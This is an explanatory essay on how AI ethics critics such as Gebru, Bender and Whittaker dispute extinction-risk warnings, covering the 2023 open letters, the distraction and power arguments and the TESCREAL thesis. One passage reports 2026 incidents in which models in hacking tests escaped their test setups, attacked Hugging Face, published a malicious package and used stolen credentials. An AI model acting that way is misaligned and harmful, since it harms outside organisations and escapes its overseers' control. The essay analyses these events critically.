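# AI ethics researchers' critique of existential risk discourse after ChatGPT

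## The critics, the 2023 open letters and the dispute over what AI can do

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next seven months, thousands of people signed public warnings about where the technology might lead. The starkest was about human extinction, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Exasperated researchers who had spent years documenting the harm AI systems already do replied that the talk of extinction rested on little evidence, drew attention away from the people AI was hurting now, and gave more power to the companies building AI.

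An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. People who worry that AI poses such a risk mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or intended system able to do most intellectual work, though definitions differ.

The dispute is roughly between two groups of researchers. The AI ethics community studies the social effects of AI systems in use, such as bias, labour conditions and accountability. The AI safety community studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

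Six critics are central to this dispute. MIT Technology Review (2020) and others regard computer scientist Timnit Gebru's work on discrimination by AI systems as leading research. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru and then joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, directs research at DAIR. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Émile Torres is a philosopher and historian of existential risk who worked with Gebru to trace the ideas behind the race to build AGI.

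### Stochastic parrots

Most of the critique's themes were in print before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. They used "language model" to mean a system that learns to predict strings of text, such as the next word. These models were growing fast, from the 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) of Google's BERT in 2019 to the 1.57 trillion of Switch-C two years later.

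Bender and colleagues' first worry was the environmental harm of training large models, and who suffers it. They cited an estimate that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The 284 tonnes included emissions from an automated search for the best design; a plain training run of BERT took about as much energy as one flight across America. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi.

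Bender and colleagues also argued that even a huge scrape of the web is not a representative sample of humanity. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so also removed pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues proposed a modest but expensive remedy, in which developers would collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

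The paper became famous for arguing that a language model has no access to meaning. A language pairs forms (sounds, letters, signs) with meanings, and a model trains on the forms alone. Bender and colleagues called such a model a stochastic parrot, which works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to go together. The text seems to make sense because readers imagine someone behind the words who means something by them, as they always do with language. Bender and colleagues attributed high scores on tests of language understanding to accidental cues in the test questions. When researchers removed the cues, the apparent understanding disappeared.

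On this account, AI's lack of understanding is itself dangerous. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The translation was fluent, but no one could be held accountable for its accuracy.

Google, where Gebru and Mitchell worked, objected to the paper before it came out. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that a vice president had ordered her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Google and Gebru disagree about whether she then resigned or was fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote to staff that the paper fell below the company's bar for publication and that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met certain demands. "We accept and respect her decision to resign," he wrote in the email, which VentureBeat quoted. Gebru says she had asked to settle a last date after her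 vacation, and that Google fired her by email and cut off her account before she got back. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for an end to AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The letter raised both near-term and more remote concerns, asking whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over all the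 jobs, and whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

More than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk, had signed the letter by 31 March, and the count later rose to 31,810. It opens with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the first source listed in its supporting note is the stochastic parrots paper.

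Mitchell and her co-authors objected to the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people means claiming only that they endorse the sentence in question, and that short-term and long-term risks should both be taken seriously. But the citation fails even by Tegmark's standard, because Bender and colleagues had described risks from systems that, in their view, have no intelligence, let alone intelligence that competes with humans'.

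On 31 March the four listed authors published a joint reply through DAIR, in which they agreed with parts of the letter (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They had themselves proposed watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, and they too did not want decisions about AI left to unelected technology leaders or, they added, to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley. But they wrote that the sensible proposals "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They objected that the phrase "powerful digital minds" suggests that something behind the text can think and act, which encourages people to trust the output and excuses the builders from responsibility. In DAIR's summary of the statement, the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying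 automated systems".

They said the letter left out the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is a little unfair, since the letter does mention propaganda and call for legal liability. But it doesn't mention the workers traumatized by filtering these systems' output or the artists whose work was used to train them.

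The rules they wanted follow from their view of who is responsible:

- Companies should make it clear whenever people encounter synthetic media.
- They should document and disclose their training data and the architecture of their models.
- They should answer in law for what their products put out.
- The people whom AI affects most, including migrants, gig workers and artists, should have a say.

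A pause appears nowhere on that list. The authors rejected the picture of a fixed road along which society can choose only its speed.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a second warning of only one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers. They included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. No leader of Meta signed. The Center also wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harms people already feel. The statement gives no mechanism by which AI might kill everyone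 and no evidence that it could, and its force came from the people who signed it.

### Is the evidence thin?

This gap is one of the main criticisms in Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025). They call people who expect advanced AI to bring catastrophe "doomers" and people who expect it to bring abundance "boosters", and they see the two groups as closely related because both believe that autonomous and powerful AI is on its way. They write that "the evidence is thin— we'd say even nonexistent" for the doomers' scenarios. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney quoted the same line in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (September 2026).

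By then AI's record looked rather different from that of 2023, and it soon changed again. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized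 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The other new evidence, which is less flattering to the companies, comes from a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. The models hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, which reported the break-in to the police before it knew the source. The damage was limited, but observers told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that this was the first real case of the loss of control that safety researchers had long feared.

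Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It described them in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four began as hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

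In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from various points in the record with the evidence altered. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt.

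In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failure. In September, it changed its view and faulted the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt at concealment.

The critics think the vocabulary is the problem. In an October 2026 interview with The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Chinese news outlet, Gebru said that in the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit vulnerabilities and tested them, and the models did so. In her account, the failure was not isolating the test. She sees the story of a super-powerful AI on the loose as a way to escape accountability, because it leads people to discuss the machine instead of the company's poor security. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney likewise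 recommend an essay by the writer Eryk Salvaggio, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, to counter the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) is an example of such coverage, and compared the event to science fiction.

Gebru has a point about isolation, and Anthropic concedes it. The company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened had the tests been cut off from the internet as intended. But poor isolation is not the whole explanation. OpenAI's models attacked the barrier itself, so better isolation there would require a barrier that could withstand the model, and how strong it must be depends on what the model can do. The model's character also matters. When Anthropic rebuilt a similar exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did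 so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is wary of reading too much into simulations. Anthropic is still responsible for its model's recklessness. An outside partner built the faulty test, but Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and ran it there without the cyber safeguards of its released models.

### Three claims that need separating

"The evidence is thin" can mean that language models understand nothing, that they lack dangerous abilities, or that they are unlikely to cause human extinction. People switch between these claims, and the events of 2026 have very different implications for each.

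The new results leave open whether models understand language. The 2021 explanation of high test scores, that models exploit accidental cues, cannot account for the Riemann proof, because there was no known answer to copy and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. But a Lean proof consists entirely of form, and the program that checks it does not need meanings either. Someone who thinks that Claude manipulates forms without understanding them can therefore accept the proof and keep that opinion, but must give up the assumption that manipulating forms can achieve little.

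The claim that language models are stochastic parrots also needs more argument than it did in 2021. Bender and colleagues reasoned from the data used to train a model to predict text, and companies now train models further by rewarding them for doing tasks well. Gebru told The Paper that such additions do not change the underlying mechanism and that the models are still stochastic parrots. Mitchell distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that contain them, and does not apply the label to those systems. Salvaggio (2026), who published a close reading of the original passage in October, calls the analogy "increasingly contested". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* concludes, probably correctly, that the claim is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that the confusion comes from the lack of a clear definition.

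The claim that models lack dangerous abilities has held up much worse. It is false for hacking, at least, because models from two companies broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Nor was it safe to infer this claim from the claim that models lack understanding, since the stochastic parrots paper lists harms caused by systems that, according to its authors, understand nothing.

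The critics' case survives in a weaker form on the question of extinction. A stolen password is very far from the end of humanity. To cause extinction by turning against people, a model would presumably need aims that outlast its task, the ability to hide them, and the means to defeat everyone trying to stop it. Anthropic saw no sign of the first two in its incidents, though it admits that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Models have acted outside their makers' control and done real damage, which is one part of the extinction scenarios, so "nonexistent" is now too strong a word for the evidence that they will kill everyone, but "thin" is still defensible.

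AI could also lead to catastrophe without being superhuman. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who objected to the Future of Life Institute citing her work in its letter, had argued in 2022 that AI already in use could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about nuclear war or the climate. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Gebru made a similar argument in an October interview. The interviewer raised American press reports that a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that US forces had been preparing to board it when an officer caught the error. Gebru said people trusted such systems with such decisions because of the story of the "machine god", and that if the result were a war between two countries, everyone's life would be in danger.

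## Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms and strengthens AI companies

Many of the critics would object to extinction warnings even if the evidence for them were better. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction takes attention, money or political effort from present harms, meaning the harms that AI systems and their makers already cause, such as discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and pollution. In steps:

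1. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

Few people dispute that resources are limited or that extinction talk uses some of them. The factual dispute is mostly about where those resources would otherwise have gone. They might have gone to something unrelated to AI, and alarm can also bring in new money. Whether present harms deserve them more depends partly on how likely extinction is. Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger will think it sensible to move effort towards preventing extinction, even if that effort is taken directly from work on bias.

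A sincere warning about extinction can distract people from present harms just as well as a cynical one. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, advises readers to treat the apocalyptic talk of chief executives as "a misdirection play". Proving this would require evidence of what the executives intend. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets their beliefs aside and argues only that the talk is a highly convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard's claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require evidence of intent.

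In an interview with Slate, which *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length, Whittaker said that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. Whittaker argued that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged implies that the threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

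An obvious reply to Whittaker is that extinction would kill low-wage workers too, and that people can worry about it without putting off other problems. But some prominent people have talked much as Whittaker describes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes two examples from 2023. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton made a comparison that one can accept or reject. Tegmark's answer is worse, because it would excuse neglecting any other problem.

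A legislative committee that holds ten hearings on AI a year, four of them on bias, might be alarmed by extinction warnings and decide to hold three on extinction. If the total stays at ten, three other hearings have to go, and bias may be left with one. But the committee might instead drop three hearings on chip exports, or hold thirteen in all, and keep all four on bias. Its members might even become interested enough in AI to add a fifth hearing on bias.

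To tell which of these happened, we would need to know how many hearings on bias the committee would have held without the warnings about extinction. Counting the hearings on extinction isn't enough, but we might be able to make an estimate from a similar committee that never heard the warnings. The same goes for grants, newspaper columns and regulators' time.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses and found little sign of them. For example, California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that useless. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute,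 which organised the pause letter. The California example is also weaker now. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and New York's governor signed another. Silva and Oduro cite both laws as signs that political attention has shifted from harms to the public towards catastrophic risk, though neither law shows that a bill on bias failed because of this shift.

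### What people worry about

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

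Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or the impact they would have. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise was not statistically significant after adjustment.

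One result suggests that extinction talk does distract from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not show this difference.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are poor evidence about budgets and laws, because a participant can give both kinds of harm the top rating, whereas a committee that can hold only ten hearings has to choose what to cover. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in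 the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes more carefully that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

Ordinary people can worry about both present harms and existential risk. In September 2026 Barrett went to a meeting in New Jersey where neighbours asked their member of Congress about data centres' use of resources and about self-improving machines taking over the world.

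### What governments did in autumn 2026

That autumn is a rough test of whether extinction talk distracts policymakers from present harms, since extinction warnings had seldom been so prominent. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, as Phillips reports, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days Altman, Amodei and Musk were all urging a slowdown. If such talk stopped officials from acting on present harms, we would expect officials to have done little about those harms that autumn.

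Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

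The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the inquiry had begun that summer. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, so alarm about models getting out of control may even have helped consumer protection.

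So extinction talk doesn't shut down action on present harms. It may still reduce it, since nobody knows how many lawsuits would have been filed that autumn without such talk. The lawsuits and the inquiry rely on existing law, which officials can enforce without waiting for Congress. A trade-off is more likely when legislators have to find time to write new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, complain that Washington is racing to regulate frontier AI with quick fixes, having never dealt with problems in the data, cloud and search markets AI depends on. But they say this neglect goes back decades, so the recent extinction warnings can't have caused most of it.

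### What researchers study

In a November 2026 study, Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers, accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers 1,282 to 1,213.

Safety papers don't seem to have displaced ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7% of a total that nearly tripled. Safety's gain in share came mostly from other kinds of paper. The critics can point to the conferences on machine learning and language processing, where the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. They can also argue that ethics would have grown faster without the competition, but that can't be tested from the counts.

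Silva and Oduro found that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race. About 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since Silva and Oduro classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem for frontier models. They acknowledge this and also looked at vocabulary, which does not depend on the classification. Several papers found that toxicity filters and other safety measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but even these papers describe the harm as an ethics problem, though it seems to be a safety problem too.

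Another of their figures counts against the distraction argument. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, deal directly with catastrophic risks, such as models that deceive their makers or help someone build a biological weapon. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, and some researchers work on interpreting models because they fear catastrophe. Still, if extinction talk has drawn researchers away from racial harm, very few of them have published on extinction at these conferences.

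The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms is stronger when applied to the rules AI companies write for themselves. Silva and Oduro note that most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company must act for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Under most of the other frameworks, a company would not have to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants.

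### The power argument

Critics argue that talk of extinction strengthens AI companies and their funders. They say it makes AI products attractive to buyers and investors, because a product that could end the world must be extremely capable. It also lets AI companies present themselves as the only people fit to guard such a dangerous technology, and governments may then leave them to police themselves. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

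On 1 October 2026, Gebru argued in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that Musk, Altman and Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told the podcaster Gil Duran (2026) that the companies are saying in code that the "good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine god, and that there will be an apocalypse if they don't. She named defence contracts and the coming stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic as motives.

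The evidence that extinction talk helps AI companies commercially is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion in funding for generative AI, nearly eight times the amount in 2022, but ChatGPT's success explains the increase more simply than the warnings do. Lennard, a critic of the companies, notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Gebru told Duran that the companies had been stepping up the rhetoric because of the listings, and also that they were now using it as an excuse not to list. Because the same motive is used to explain both listing and not listing, it explains very little about why the companies issue warnings.

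The claim about guardians is stronger. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour recounts how OpenAI's founders justified the company in 2015 partly by the fear of what AI might do, and set it up to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The idea that only careful people can be trusted with AI has thus been a reason to start AI companies, whether or not it is true.

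### The White House accord

Two days before Gebru's October interview, President Trump and the leaders of the AI industry signed a set of voluntary safety standards. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those at the White House. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the document's full name as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Six companies have until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

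This is close to what the power argument predicts. Amodei and Musk spent part of September warning of disaster and ended the month making promises instead of facing new laws. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays is a weak check on it. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes ebullient founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week.

But it is much harder to show that the warnings produced the accord. In mid-September, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, had called Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation was needed, and a president with that view hardly needs warnings about extinction to prefer voluntary rules. Meta got the same terms as the others, although none of its leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement. The accord also did not stop the states from suing OpenAI, or the FTC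 from pursuing its inquiry, about two weeks later. Gebru is right that self-policing suits the companies, but the case that extinction talk led to it is weak.

### Seymour against Phillips

Many of the people who warn about extinction are working against the AI companies, which counts against the view that the warnings are a sales pitch. Phillips points to the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI, a ban the companies' investors certainly do not want. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), argues that managing existential risk will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Even Merchant, who is sure that AI will not exterminate anyone, thinks the idea that it could may help the movement against big technology companies (*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, 2026).

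Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published Seymour's essay on 16 September 2026 and Phillips's the next day. Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour had earlier dismissed AI risk on social media as a public relations game, but in the essay he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He argues that people who fear AI keep building it because they use the fear as their justification, reasoning that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. This makes the power argument stronger because it no longer depends on anyone lying.

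Seymour also thinks the warnings rely on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A language model has goals only in the sense that ascribing them helps people predict its behaviour, as with a thermostat. But the extinction scenario depends on goals that cause things and give rise to further goals, such as staying switched on. This may be a reason to doubt that AI will turn against humanity, but it doesn't address misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. And a system that acts in every respect as though it wants to stay on will be hard to switch off, whether or not it wants anything.

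Phillips replies that there is a real wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf. He grants that earlier technology hype makes suspicion reasonable, but says it "should not substitute for examining evidence". He also names people who don't sell AI, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banks' infrastructure. Those risks fall far short of extinction, as Phillips more or less concedes when he writes that one can find extinction implausible and still think AI far more dangerous than sceptics like Seymour allow.

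Phillips is right about the logic. A company's interest in a warning is a good reason to check it with outsiders, but it doesn't give us reason to think the warning is false. Such checking is difficult because, as Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American, companies' own labs write too much of the published research on AI, and so do university researchers who get an outsized share of their money from the industry.

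### Anthropic's delay

A company that believed its own warnings would presumably slow down, even to its own disadvantage. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

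Critics of the companies could fairly say that Anthropic is giving up little for good publicity, since it gains a reputation for restraint while hardly delaying the danger. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic gives up little, because it measures how much time the world gains, not what Anthropic loses. In a close race, a six-week delay could hurt Anthropic badly even if it gives everyone else only an extra weekend. But the delay is also the kind of self-policing Gebru objects to, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

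## The TESCREAL argument about the ideas behind the race to build AGI

Money and publicity only partly explain why people who think AGI might kill everyone keep trying to build it. Gebru and Torres also point to these people's beliefs about the future. They argue that seven related ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and that all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity's hereditary "stock". Their initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

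The acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand. Gebru and Torres started a joint paper in late 2022 and kept having to explain that some philosopher or investor belonged to four or five of these movements at once. Torres introduced the term to general readers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024. Torres had been a longtermist for years, while Gebru worked in a neighbouring field and was exasperated by these movements. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, she recalled that ten years earlier she could ignore the people who wanted to save the world from AI, but by 2023 they were funding much of her field.

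### The ideologies

Transhumanists think people should use technology to re-engineer themselves until they become "posthuman", perhaps with indefinitely long lives or far greater intelligence. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and regards the next three ideologies as variations on it.

Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its institute in 1988, and its members thought that intelligence and order could grow without limit if governments left free markets alone. Singularitarians expect AI to start improving itself, faster and faster, until the world changes too quickly for anyone to follow. They call this the Singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects in 2045. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out modern cosmism in a 2010 manifesto. Cosmists want sentient AIs, and human minds uploaded to computers, to spread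 through the universe and redesign it, including space and time.

Rationalism with a capital R is more a community than a doctrine. It formed around LessWrong, the website Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where members try to reason better by using probability theory and catching their own biases. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains Gebru and Torres's paper, many members concluded that the best use of a well-trained mind is to work on AI.

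### Why one label

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's four grounds for treating the seven ideologies as a single bundle. The first is that they descend from eugenics, a word Francis Galton coined in 1883. What Gebru and Torres call first-wave eugenics tried to increase births among people its supporters considered fit and to reduce or prevent births among everyone else. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template.

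Second-wave eugenics emerged late in the twentieth century, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within one generation, rather than the many that selective breeding takes, and by individual choice instead of state order. Gebru and Torres put transhumanism in this wave. They link the two waves mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

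The movements also share members. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel got the term from Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind.

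People in these movements also tend to think that AGI will end the world as we know it, either by abolishing disease, death and scarcity or by destroying humanity. Gebru and Torres compare this belief to religion.

The evidence of discriminatory attitudes includes an email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has since apologised for a slur in the email but, according to Torres, not for the claim. In 2002, his list of existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have too many children. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a scoring system for its members that, according to a former effective altruist, deducted points for an IQ below 120.

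The last ground for the argument is funding. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and he, Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. Globaia reports that Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

### Systems with no defined task

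Gebru and Torres think these beliefs do harm whether or not anyone builds AGI. They object to what they call unscoped systems, meaning systems built for no defined task. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Engineers need to know what a product is for to test whether it is safe, and a description this broad gives them little to test against.

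By contrast, the makers of a tool that spots diseased cassava plants in photographs can test it on 1,000 photographs they did not use in training, 400 of them showing diseased plants, and count its mistakes. If the tool misses 20 of the 400, it misses 5%, and an agronomist can judge whether that rate is acceptable for farmers. The makers can also warn buyers that nobody has tried the tool on maize.

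Meta advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Nobody can draw a representative sample of tasks from a description that open-ended. Users got Galactica to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build a machine that does everything and build well-defined tools instead.

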